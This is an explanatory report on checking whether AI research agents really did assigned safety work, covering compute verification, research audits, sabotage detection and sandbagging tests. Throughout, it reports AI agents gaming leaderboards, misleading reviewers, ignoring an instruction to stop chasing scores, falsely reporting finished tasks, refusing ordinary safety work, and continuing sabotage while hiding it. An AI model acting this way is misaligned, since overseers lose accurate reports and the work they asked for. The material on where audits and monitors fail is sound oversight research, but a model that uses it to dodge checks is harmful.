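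Checkpoints also take up a lot of storage. A model with 8 billion parameters might need 128 gigabytes per checkpoint, including the extra numbers the training program needs to resume. The 12 long runs would then produce about 147 terabytes. Nguyen and colleagues reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17 by fingerprinting the checkpoints, drawing the sample during the run and deleting the rest. The trainer must commit to the fingerprints before the sample is drawn. Otherwise, it could forge most of the run and do real training only for the segments it knows the lab will check.

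Drawing segments to check while the run is still going gives the trainer another way to cheat. If it knows there will be ten draws and sees the tenth, it can forge everything after that point. The lab can keep the draws secret from its agents. It can also give every segment the same independent chance of selection, as *Towards TEE-Certified DP* does for training steps, so that the trainer can't tell whether a draw is the last.

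### One run can serve two purposes

Suppose job 0147, one of the long comparison runs, passes every check. Its power draw looks like training, its code and data are the approved ones, and the rerun reproduces the model. The lab now has strong evidence that the job matched its label. But honesty training can also improve a product, so a product team might have launched the same run, with the same power readings, files and weights. Whether the run counts as safety work therefore depends on the definition in the assignment. The rerun also cannot establish whether the result is sound, because a flawed deception test would give the same misleading score again.

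The lab can still check what happened to the model after training. The assignment forbids copying trained models out of the project, so a copy on a product team's server would break that rule even if the training run was legitimate.

### What outside inspectors can see

A lab that inspects its own cluster can read every program and data file, so it can catch run 14 with the second test and may need only a few reruns. Treaty inspectors may not have that access, because a company or government won't want to reveal its code and models to a rival. Seferis and Fist write that even cloud companies don't collect their customers' code and data, because that would violate customers' privacy.

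Baker and colleagues propose letting inspectors run their tests on a small computing cluster that both sides have examined and secured, so that the inspectors can learn whether a job matched its description without taking the code away. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a similar plan, in which devices record the data passing between machines, and computers with no network connection examine a random sample of it. Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies they describe do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them.

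Inspectors without such a cluster would have to rely more on power readings, which were the least useful test for the lab. The published detection rates come mostly from single chips or small groups. For whole data centers, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses simulated power records. Inspectors would also have to find undeclared chips, and Rahman (2026) estimates in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that a developer could spread large training runs over many small sites, at a higher cost.

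Power readings would be of little help in verifying a promise to spend a certain share of compute on safety. A company could train its next product on the chips it had set aside for safety research, and inspectors would see the training they expected. The readings might be enough for a treaty that bans large training runs, because inspectors would only need to know that training was taking place.

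## Auditing the research that the agents hand in

A job can match its label and still give a wrong answer, so after checking the jobs, the lab also has to audit the code, data, results and report that the agents hand in after the 14 days.

### The order of an audit

An audit of the deception project could go through five steps.

1. Completeness: did the agents hand in everything the assignment lists, including the scores of all 34 trained models?
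2. Match: does every number in the report agree with the logs?
3. Rerun: does the main result appear again when someone other than the agents repeats the experiment?
4. Unseen data: does the winning method still work on a test that the agents had no access to?
5. Design and omissions: could these experiments have answered the question, and what did the agents leave out?

Software can do most of the first two steps in minutes. The next two need compute, and the last needs an expert's time. The later steps also depend on the earlier ones. For example, testing a model on new questions is pointless if it isn't the model described in the report.

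Completeness comes first because an auditor who has only the report can find very little. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, had an AI model look for four kinds of methodological error in papers by two automated research systems. Half of the papers contained the error it was looking for. With the paper alone, the model was right 51 percent of the time, about the same as chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74 percent of the time, catching 78 percent of the flawed projects and wrongly flagging 30 percent of the sound ones. A current model would probably make better use of the logs than the 2025 model used in the study, but no model can find a discarded experiment in a paper that never mentions it.

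The same two systems sometimes tested their methods on part of the data, or on data they had made up, without saying so in the paper. In three runs, one of them reported 100 percent accuracy on a task where the researchers had planted enough wrong labels to limit an honest score to 70 or 80 percent.

In the deception project, the auditor would compare the list of models in the report with the job log, which includes 544 GPU-hours of repeated runs. An agent may have repeated a run because the first one crashed or to try for a better score. If the first run finished, the report should give both scores.

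A program can do the second step if the agents have to state the source of every number. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested such a program on 74 small scientific calculations and a faulty copy of each. The program flagged all 49 faulty copies in which the report, the results file and the log did not fully match, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared in all three.

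A match therefore shows only that the documents agree, and anyone who invents a result can make them agree. Keeping the logs out of the agents' reach makes this harder, but a faulty scoring program will still write the wrong score to a protected log. In Dong's study, an AI auditor that read the same files flagged 23 of the 25 consistent copies, usually by working out the right answer from the code, which it could not do for a training run that takes 384 GPU-hours.

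The lab therefore has to rerun the main result. This time it should use new random seeds instead of the recorded ones, to check whether the result was luck. One long run of the winning method and a test of the trained model take 416 GPU-hours, about 4 percent of the budget.

The tolerance has to suit the size of the effect. Rerunning the code in Dong's study missed four faults because the correct results were so close to zero that the resulting errors fell within the tolerance. If the agents claim to have cut deception from 3 percent to 1 percent, a tolerance of two percentage points would accept a rerun that showed no reduction at all.

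For the fourth step, the lab should write a second deception test before the project starts and keep it on a machine that the agents can't reach. Testing all 12 models from the long runs would take 384 GPU-hours. After the spring 2026 experiment, Anthropic tested the agents' two best methods on data sets the agents had not seen. The lab should also try the winning method on the models its customers use, because the gain from that experiment did not carry over to production.

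### Research that can be scored

The first four steps work well when a test can measure success. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes the project in which Claude worked on ten alignment failures. Much of the project's design guards against misleading results.

Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure at a time, for up to 48 hours. The failures included deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could read each other's results on a forum and leaderboard.

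The score came from three to five public benchmarks for each failure. For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

closed fraction = (trained model's score − original model's score) ÷ (perfect score − original model's score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes 60 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, its ordinary average is 40 percent, but its geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't score well by improving on one easy benchmark and ignoring the rest.

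The agents knew which benchmarks counted but never saw the test questions. Each failure also had a held-out benchmark. The agents knew no details about it, and the operating system blocked their access to its files. On all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the original model on the held-out benchmark.

For each failure, Chen and colleagues then picked the leading method with the best hidden score for two further tests. Because they had used the hidden benchmark to choose these methods, it was no longer a neutral test of them, so they used Petri, a tool for behavioral audits, instead. In a Petri audit, one AI model invents new situations to provoke the failure over several turns of conversation, and a judge model rates the worst behavior. The chosen methods did better than the original models on almost every failure and conversation length. They also kept their gains on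 models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

In a later experiment, agents running the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. They reached a Petri score of 65 percent in about 60 hours, close to the released model's 72 percent. But this time the agents were optimizing the Petri score itself. A test is no longer independent once a lab uses it as a target, so the 65 percent is weaker evidence than the earlier Petri results.

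The check on capabilities was also weaker than it sounds. Anthropic summarizes the fixes as working without degrading the models' capabilities, but in the full report, the models' instruction-following scores fell on all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 percentage points on five of them, including deception. The methods passed because the test had only 200 prompts, so the check rejects only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it rules out a collapse but does not certify that capability is unchanged.

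### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety, who had up to eight hours to develop them. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea, and the agents reached that point after 6.4 hours on average.

An auditor would object to this comparison for three reasons. The agents constantly tested and improved their ideas, which the human researchers could not do. The agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat.

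The size of the agents' lead also depends on the comparison. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average across several runs, while the human ideas averaged 20 percent. But it describes the agents' best method as 20 percent better than the best human proposal, a much smaller lead. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison and suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

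### Why a high score can still mislead

Trying many methods improves the best score even if none of them works better than the others. Suppose the deception test has 200 questions, and all 20 methods in the pilot runs produce models that actually deceive 30 percent of the time. Chance moves each measured rate by about 3 points. If these errors are independent, the best of the 20 methods will appear to deceive about 24 percent of the time, and the best of 150 about 21 percent. On a fresh set of questions, the rate should return to about 30 percent.

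Some agents exploit this deliberately. Chen and colleagues had a monitor read the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, it used training data that copied the format of a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer. Some attempts fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating because the agents still tend to reveal it in their reasoning, but warns that this might not hold for future models.

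A system can also select results by test score without planning to cheat. Luo and colleagues gave the two automated systems five candidate results and recorded which one each system chose to report. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. One system had never chosen that candidate before the reversal, but chose it 49 percent of the time afterward. The other system's rate rose from 1 to 10 percent. Both systems were using test scores to choose which result to report, which makes the test an unreliable measure of how good that result is.

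Three projects at Arcadia Impact, whose alignment team runs research agents and studies their logs, show what this looks like over a whole run. In each, four to six Claude agents submitted work to a leaderboard, often a couple of hundred times over about 16 hours.

The first project was to teach a model artificial concepts without making it less coherent. The best score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. The team then looked at what individual agents had done. One had stopped its own work to copy a competitor. Another had skipped the public test and optimized against the hidden one, which was possible because every submission returned a score on the hidden test. A third had decided that this score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical versions in a row.

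In the second project, the agents had to train a hidden behavior into a model so that it would survive further training. They reached the highest possible score almost at once, so the score could no longer guide them. They then built their own harder tests, used them to improve their methods, and produced what the team considered its most successful run. The same thing happened when the team repeated the run. Two runs of one task are not enough to show that agents do better research without a target score, but they show that agents don't always need one. Even in this project, the agents' descriptions of their work became so hard to understand that the team struggled to verify it.

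The third project was to gather evidence for a blog post, which an AI judge scored. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had worked out that the judge's scores varied by chance, and were resubmitting the same text to get a higher score by luck. The team told them to go back to real research, but the agents prioritized their original instruction to raise the score. In a repeat of the project, one agent restarted with an empty memory and began to collect new evidence. When it lost first place on the leaderboard, it went back to chasing the score.

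The team found much of this by copying an agent's conversation partway through and asking the copy what it was trying to achieve. The copy can lie, so its answers are most useful for deciding which logs to read.

A lab can limit these problems by using the hidden test only once, at the end, and never showing the agents their scores on it. It should also report how many attempts the best score was chosen from. Chen and colleagues added a useful check on explanations by requiring each agent to write a short paper on its method, without results, before training. The system froze the text so that the agent could not change its account of the method after seeing the score. A monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed or if the paper left out something important.

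### Research without a score

Much safety research has no test that an agent could optimize. In the deception project, the agents might conclude that one method works because it makes the model use its own beliefs, or that another isn't worth pursuing. To check such conclusions, an auditor has to judge the design of the experiments.

Researchers at Redwood Research, a safety research organization, measured how well people can carry out such audits (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026, *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*). A human researcher stood in for a future AI agent that wants to mislead its developers. The researcher carried out ten new safety research projects honestly and also produced 12 versions meant to reach a wrong conclusion. Each of the 22 resulting traces includes code, results, a report, and a log of commands and file changes.

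The 25 auditors performed 104 audits, each with 90 minutes of active work. They knew that about half of the traces contained sabotage. They had two AI-written audits of each trace, could use other AI agents, and could rerun code or do new experiments with no limit on compute. After each audit they learned the truth about that trace, so they could learn from practice, but their results did not clearly improve.

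These conditions are better than most labs could offer for routine checks, but the auditors did little better than chance. Their AUROC was 0.59, which means that an audit of a sabotaged trace ended with higher suspicion than an audit of an honest one 59 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would score 0.5. The median auditor put the chance of sabotage at 54 percent for the sabotaged traces and 40 percent for the honest ones. Answering 50 percent every time would have given a slightly smaller average squared error.

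Auditors found it even harder to identify the specific problem. The sabotaged traces contained 33 separate acts of sabotage, which Shenoy and colleagues call mechanisms. Auditors had 155 chances to identify a mechanism, and did so fully 27 times (17 percent) and partly 14 times. In 32 of the 55 audits of sabotaged traces, the auditor found none of the mechanisms that mattered most to the conclusion.

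Two signs that a reviewer might look for were also of little help. Traces whose conclusions were further from the honest ones did not attract noticeably more suspicion. An unexpected result is weak evidence because even honest results are hard to predict. When researchers predicted the outcomes of six of the honest projects, only about 40 percent of their predictions were fully right.

The study is small. The 95 percent interval for the human AUROC runs from 0.37 to 0.77, so the auditors might be no better than chance or moderately good. One person, who had already completed the honest versions, produced all the sabotage, and other people or AI agents might be easier or harder to catch. The study shows that this kind of audit can fail badly under good conditions, but it doesn't give a detection rate that a lab could rely on.

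### AI models as auditors

Shenoy and colleagues gave the same traces to nine AI models, which could read everything but not run experiments. The three that identified the most compare with the human auditors as follows:

| Auditor | AUROC | Mechanisms fully identified | AUROC lead over humans (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans with AI help | 0.59 | 17 percent | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.73 | 32 percent | 0.14 (−0.04 to 0.33) |
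| GPT-6 Astra | 0.74 | 26 percent | 0.15 (−0.11 to 0.39) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.65 | 27 percent | 0.06 (−0.16 to 0.26) |

Every interval for the models' lead over the humans includes zero, as do those for the share of mechanisms identified. The models are probably better at finding mechanisms, since each of the three beat the humans in at least 94 percent of resamples when partial answers earned half credit. The evidence that they are better at telling sabotaged from honest research is weaker. The researchers had developed the models' instructions on four of the ten projects, but the lead remained when those were left out. On the other six, Fable 5.1 had an AUROC of 0.79 and the humans 0.51.

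Several audits of the same trace together found more than one did. With half credit for partial answers, one human audit earned 22 percent of the possible credit, two together earned 34 percent, and all the human audits of a trace together earned 47 percent. One audit by Fable 5.1 earned 37 percent, and two together earned 45 percent.

Dividing the time between people also helped. For the most important mechanisms, three people's combined findings earned 39 percent of the credit after 30 minutes each, while one person's findings earned 25 percent after 90 minutes. These scores assume that someone can pick out the right diagnosis from all the suggestions. The auditors' confidence was a poor guide, with a median of 30 percent for suggestions that were right and 20 percent for the others. Thirteen of the 33 mechanisms were not fully identified by any human or model.

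More readings also bring more false alarms. In another part of Dong's study, an AI auditor looked for bugs in short programs that had already passed their visible tests. It caught about 11 percent of the faulty programs in one reading. Across eight readings, it caught 30 percent but also flagged 16 percent of the correct programs.

The wording of the task made an even larger difference. Dong had the auditor check one step of a scientific program, first with a description of the whole problem and then with a description centered on that step. The second description cut false alarms from 69 to 36 percent, but it also cut detection from 88 to 73 percent. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate and the instructions that produced it. The lab should also give its auditors the written assignment, so that they don't criticize the agents for omitting work nobody asked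 for.

Simple programs can catch data faults that AI auditors miss. Dong planted faults in 140 small data tables. A program that checked each table against its documentation flagged 92 of them, and an AI auditor flagged 65. Together they flagged 112, because the auditor caught some mixed units and swapped columns that the program missed. But the auditor never caught duplicated rows or a shuffled column, since finding them would have required comparing many rows. The lab should use both kinds of check on the training data in the deception project.

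### What a flag is worth when sabotage is rare

Half of the traces in the Redwood study contained sabotage. If a lab's agents sabotage their work much less often, most flagged runs will be honest. The share of flagged runs that really contain sabotage is

*p* × *t* ÷ (*p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

where *p* is the share of all runs that contain sabotage, *t* is the share of sabotaged runs that auditors flag, and *f* is the share of honest runs they flag.

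If the human auditors flag every trace they consider at least 54 percent likely to be sabotaged, they catch 51 percent of the sabotaged traces and wrongly flag 31 percent of the honest ones. Suppose a lab has 10,000 runs and 1 percent of them contain sabotage. At these rates, the auditors would flag 51 of the 100 sabotaged runs and 3,069 of the 9,900 honest ones, so about 1.6 percent of their 3,120 flags would be correct.

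The 1 percent is an assumption, and auditors who knew that sabotage was rare would probably flag fewer runs. Still, one audit provides little evidence about whether a run was sabotaged. A flag raises the chance of sabotage from 1 percent to 1.6 percent, and a clean audit lowers it to 0.7 percent. An investigator who spent one working day on each flagged run would need about 14 years to find the 51 sabotaged runs among them, and would miss the 49 that the audits didn't flag.

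To make half of the flags correct at the same detection rate, the lab would need to cut its false-alarm rate from 31 percent to about 0.5 percent. Raising the confidence required for a flag doesn't achieve this in the Redwood data. When auditors had to be at least 70 percent sure, they caught 12 of 55 sabotaged cases and flagged 10 of 49 honest ones. At 90 percent, they caught two sabotaged cases and flagged no honest ones. But with only 49 honest audits, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6 percent, and false flags would then far outnumber correct ones.

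A lab should therefore not shut down an agent or reject its work because a single audit of this kind raised suspicion. Flags can help a lab decide which runs to examine first, but only slightly. The same number of investigations would find about 1.6 times as many sabotaged runs among flagged runs as in a random sample. Before it acts, a lab needs evidence with far fewer false positives, such as a log entry that contradicts the report or a rerun that gives a different result.

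### Using audits to find errors

The same audits are more useful if the lab looks for flaws in the research without asking whether they were deliberate. Honest projects contain bugs and poor choices too, and a bug in the deception test misleads the company whatever its cause. Errors are also likely to be far more common than sabotage, so auditors looking for any flaw have a better chance of finding one.

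Some apparent false alarms about sabotage will correctly identify accidental mistakes. In Dong's study of reported results, the AI auditor flagged 12 of the 74 items that were supposed to be correct. Eight of the flags pointed to real defects that Dong had introduced by accident, and four were wrong. The Redwood data can't show how often this happens in whole research projects. On the sabotaged traces, human auditors suggested 259 fixes with a stated confidence, and 64 of them matched a planted mechanism. Nobody reran the experiments to check whether the other 195 would have improved the research.

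For this purpose, the lab should ask each auditor for a specific flaw and a proposed fix, as Shenoy and colleagues did, and then try the fix. In the deception project, a pilot run and its test take 80 GPU-hours, so trying five fixes would take 400. If a fix changes which method wins, the lab has learned something important without proving anyone's intent. If it makes no difference, the lab can drop the objection. A pilot run may be too short to reveal some problems, so a fix that could overturn the main conclusion should get a long run.

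Testing the suggestions also partly solves the problem with pooled audits, because the lab no longer has to guess which diagnosis is right. The lab might have three people audit the project for half an hour each, add two AI audits, merge duplicate suggestions and test the most serious ones first.

This approach can't reveal a flaw that no auditor suggests. Shenoy and colleagues propose, but did not test, having a second, weaker AI model repeat the experiment without seeing the original results, so that auditors could compare the two sets of results. In the deception project, repeating the comparison between the winning method and the company's usual one on the larger model would take 2,368 GPU-hours, including tests, or 22 percent of the budget. That is too much compute to use on every project, but reasonable before the company trains its main product with the method. Whoever repeats the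 experiment should also choose their own way of measuring deception, because reusing the agents' test would repeat any flaw in it.

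## Telling withheld effort from honest failure

Suppose the agents in the running example report that none of their 20 methods reduced deception by much, and the earlier checks find nothing wrong. The problem may be hard, or the agents may have sandbagged.

The compute records can't distinguish withheld effort from honest failure, because a pilot run of a deliberately weak method takes the same 48 GPU-hours as a run of a promising one. A sandbagging agent also has a reason to use its whole compute budget, since unusually low usage would attract attention.

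A weak result is little evidence that an agent withheld effort. Suppose 1 percent of agents sandbag, sandbagging agents always fail, and honest agents fail at 60 percent of similar projects. A failure then raises the chance that the agent sandbagged from 1 percent to about 1.7 percent. To learn more, the lab has to find out what the agents were able to do.

### Matched tasks with known answers

The lab can give the agent two sets of tasks whose answers the lab already knows. One set is ordinary engineering and the other serves safety research, but both need the same skills. For example, the agent might look for a planted bug in a program that trains a model to write shorter answers, and for a similar bug in one that trains a model to deceive less. An agent that holds back only on safety work should do worse on the safety set.

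Suppose the agent solves 40 of 50 ordinary tasks and 30 of 50 equally hard safety tasks, a gap of 20 percentage points. The uncertainty in that gap is

standard error = √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50 + 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.089

or 8.9 points. The gap is therefore about 2.2 standard errors, and the 95 percent interval for the true difference runs from 2.5 to 37.5 points. An agent that tried equally hard on both sets would fall at least ten tasks behind on safety about 2 percent of the time. That is suggestive for a single agent, but a lab that tested 20 honest agents would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing such a gap at least once.

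A careful agent might hold back much less. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 75 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level, the lab needs this many tasks in each set:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,090

If each of those 2,180 tasks needed a pilot run, the comparison would use almost ten times the project's budget. If each task took ten minutes on one chip, it would take about 363 GPU-hours. But short tasks test narrow skills, and an agent could solve all of them and still withhold a good idea from the main project.

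The lab needs fewer tasks if it pairs them. It gives the same task to two copies of the agent that share no memory, and tells one that the task serves safety research and the other that it serves an ordinary purpose. Only pairs with different outcomes are informative. If 15 percent of pairs differ, about 470 pairs are enough to detect the same five-point fall. Pairing also removes most of the doubt about whether the two sets were equally hard, because only the stated purpose changes.

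*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows another check, for multiple-choice tasks, from clinical psychology, where a patient who scores far worse than guessing must know the right answers and be avoiding them. On 50 questions with four options each, a guesser averages 12.5 right answers and gets five or fewer less than 1 percent of the time. The small models in the study did not score far below chance when told to underperform. They favored certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that one of them, Llama-3-8B, put 58 percent of its answers on two of the options. That pattern is also a warning sign, but a more capable model could learn to spread its wrong answers as an honest one does.

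### A blind trial of the detection methods

In December 2025, researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the research organization FAR.AI published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a blind trial of how well people can find sandbagging models. The trial was a game between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the red team prove that the ability was still there. The other three performed as well as they could, but the red team gave two of them odd habits that might look suspicious.

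The blue team had to find the sandbaggers. It had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, then another 80 in which it could also train the models. The table gives the team's estimate of the probability that each model sandbagged on at least one test.

| Model | What it did | Before training was allowed | After training was allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
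| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25 percent | 96 percent |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking tasks | 93 percent | 49 percent |
| Baobab | Honest, overused double negatives | 92 percent | 92 percent |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switched languages | 91 percent | 49 percent |
| Yew | Honest copy of a small model | 95 percent | 95 percent |

In the first phase, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly accused all three honest models. It wrote that only Cedar, the sandbagger it had missed, should be deployed. In the second phase, it caught the other sandbagger but missed the first, and wrongly accused two honest models. It classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while coin tosses would have averaged two and a half.

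Five models are too few to give a detection rate. The rules rewarded extreme answers, so the blue team probably overstated its confidence. The red team had also worked hard to win. In an earlier trial game with simpler models, the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models by reading transcripts and did not accuse any honest models.

Reading transcripts failed in the main game because suspicious reviewers can find something wrong with almost any model. For example, an AI investigator treated Baobab's score of 49.9 percent on a science test as a sign that the model was aiming for exactly half. Prompting also failed, because even unrelated prompts improved the honest models' performance. The team had tried prompts ranging from standard advice to Bible verses.

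A lab could also ask the model whether it sandbags, but models that don't sandbag sometimes say they do. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 such questions to several ordinary models. Llama-3.3-70B falsely admitted to sandbagging on three of the questions and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on six, while three models from other developers made no false confessions.

### Comparison with other models

A model that scores well below others of its size may be holding back. The blue team used this reasoning, with a small honest model as its reference, and it misled them about both Yew, which was honest, and Cedar, which was sandbagging. Yew was the reference model padded with layers that did nothing, so it performed like a small model despite its size, and the team became almost certain that it was sandbagging. Cedar had learned to imitate the small model's answers, which made its mistakes look honest.

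Ability doesn't rise smoothly with size either. The small reference model scored 97 percent at tic-tac-toe, better than some much larger models.

Another model is more useful to a lab for checking whether two sets of tasks are equally hard. Suppose a trusted model solves 35 of the 50 ordinary tasks and 34 of the 50 safety tasks. The safety tasks seem only slightly harder, and subtracting the trusted model's two-point gap from the agent's 20-point gap leaves 18 points that difficulty does not explain. But the trusted model's scores are uncertain too, which raises the standard error from 8.9 points to 12.9. The gap falls from 2.2 standard errors to 1.4, so the lab would need a larger trial before relying on the result.

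The trusted model should preferably come from another developer. Two models with similar training may withhold effort on the same tasks, and their scores would then match.

### Further training

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. The blue team's best method was to train each model on one correct solution that a stronger model wrote to a test question. A model that already has an ability should need very little training to use it, while one that lacks it can't learn much from one example.

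The method worked on Cedar. Cedar's scores rose roughly in line with how much it had been holding back, and ended above its scores with the password. The team ran out of time to try the method on Oak's hacking tasks. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 points.

Honest models also improved with training, so the size of a gain is a poor measure of withheld effort. Baobab gained 10 points on a hard science test, and the reference model gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. At tic-tac-toe, most models became nearly perfect because the opponent always played the same way and the example contained the winning moves. The team also kept whichever stage of training gave the highest score, which favors large gains even where nothing was hidden. Oak gained 35 points from training but only 13 from its password.

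The training example also has to come from the right kind of task. Training Cedar on one test usually improved its performance on the others, because it was holding back broadly. Training Oak on reasoning or programming did not improve its hacking, so the team became less suspicious of Oak even though it was sandbagging.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. A lab could train its agents on examples of good safety research before the project starts and accept any improvement without asking why it occurred. They warn that this may work less well on a model that has its own reasons to hold back than on a password-locked model, which follows a habit the red team gave it. A model with its own reasons might perform well during training to avoid being changed, then withhold effort again afterward.

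### Noise in the model's weights

Deliberate underperformance may depend on a more delicate mechanism than the ability it hides. If so, small random changes to the weights could disrupt the sandbagging first, and the model's score would rise. An honest model should only get worse. Researchers measure the effect with a ratio:

improvement ratio = best score at any noise level ÷ score without noise

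In earlier tests on models instructed to sandbag, the ratio was typically about 2. In the auditing game's models, which learned to sandbag through training, it averaged 1.094 on tasks where they sandbagged and 1.038 on tasks where they did not. The difference is statistically significant but too small to help with a single model. For an agent that solved 30 of 50 tasks, the two ratios correspond to about 33 and 31 tasks.

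Even honest performance usually improves a little because the ratio uses the best of several noisy scores. The method also takes a lot of compute for agents. With five noise levels and four random versions of each, 50 tasks require 1,000 runs.

### Readings of internal activations

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. A lab that owns the model can record them and train a probe, a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in them. The blue team built its probes by telling each model to play an honest or a dishonest character and recording how its activations differed. If the pattern for dishonesty appears while the model works on a test, the model may be deceiving the tester.

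The probes were the most successful method in the first phase. They gave Cedar clearly raised scores on many tests, and no other model scored so consistently high. But the team didn't trust the probes enough to accuse Cedar. Double negatives also raised the probe scores, which made Baobab look deceptive. Maple looked deceptive because the team had compared it with too narrow a set of normal conversations. On Oak, the probe scores were no higher when the model sandbagged than when it had its password.

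The researchers later examined Cedar and Oak with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can often interpret. They found some features linked to errors and incorrect information. But in the honest model from which the red team had made both sandbaggers, the strongest feature was about refusing unethical requests, although the model had refused nothing. A blind auditor could easily have mistaken that for evidence of sandbagging.

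Newer work has made the false-alarm problem look worse. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (*Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, 2026) found that probes trained to tell a sandbagging model from its original version also flagged 99 percent of examples from harmlessly retrained models. Probes trained on better comparisons met the researchers' standard in only one of five new training runs. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that probes work differently from model to model and carry over poorly between types of deception. A high probe score can help a lab decide which agent to test further, but it is weak grounds for accusing an agent of withholding effort.

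### Tests of whether models undermine safety research

The methods so far test for hidden ability. AISI has also tested whether models undermine safety research when they get the chance, including by doing it badly on purpose.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version. The tested model believes it is a research assistant inside an AI company. A second model simulates the company's users and computers, writing the users' messages and the results of every command. The tasks include making training data and choosing monitors, often to change how an AI model behaves, and in some scenarios that model is the tested model itself. An AI judge flags possible sabotage, and people review its flags.

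AISI found no confirmed sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. The judge raised some flags, but every one that people reviewed was a false alarm. However, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused to help, objecting, for example, to weakening a model's self-preservation or to taking part in their own training. Sonnet 4.5 even refused to help AISI staff format the scenario descriptions for the study.

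When the two models worked alone, they often reported finishing tasks they hadn't attempted. A lab that looked only at completed jobs would miss this, but the trace would show it immediately.

In April 2026, UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* again reported no unprompted sabotage of the research, this time across 297 scenarios. The two newest models, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, almost never refused.

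AISI also added a continuation test, in which a separate model began to sabotage a task. AISI cut off the work partway through and gave it to the tested model as if the tested model had done it. The tested model could then correct the problem or continue the sabotage. A similar situation can arise in real projects, where one agent may take over another's unfinished work.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) includes AISI's results for two later models. The table shows how often each model actively continued the sabotage and, in the June results, how often it refused part of a safety task.

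| Model | Continued sabotage, April | Continued sabotage, June | Refused in part, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 percent | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 percent | | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 percent | 2 percent | 14.6 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 percent | 1 percent | 18.1 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | | 1 percent | 15.5 percent |
| Claude Mythos 5 | | 14 percent | 7.2 percent |

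The April and June figures are not directly comparable because AISI tested pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 in April, then tested the released versions in more realistic scenarios in June. In the June tests, Mythos 5 never sabotaged research unprompted, but it continued sabotage seven times as often as Mythos Preview.

Mythos 5 also tended to hide what it was doing. When the inherited work included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos 5 continued the sabotage, its reasoning and its output disagreed in 69 percent of cases. The rate was about the same for Mythos Preview but zero for Opus 4.8. AISI is unsure what the continuation results mean for real work, since a model may never inherit sabotaged work, and it is unclear whether models that continue sabotage are also more likely to start it.

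Partial refusals are far more common than sabotage, and they complicate the matched comparison. Suppose an agent openly refuses to do part of the work on 15 percent of its safety tasks, and each of those tasks counts as a failure. If it solves 80 percent of the rest, it will solve about 34 of 50 safety tasks, compared with 40 of 50 ordinary tasks, without concealing anything. That would explain six of the ten missing tasks in the example, so a lab should count open refusals separately before it looks for hidden ones.

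### When a model recognizes the test

A clean record is weaker evidence if the models can tell that they are in a test, because a model inclined to sabotage has good reason to behave well when it expects someone to check.

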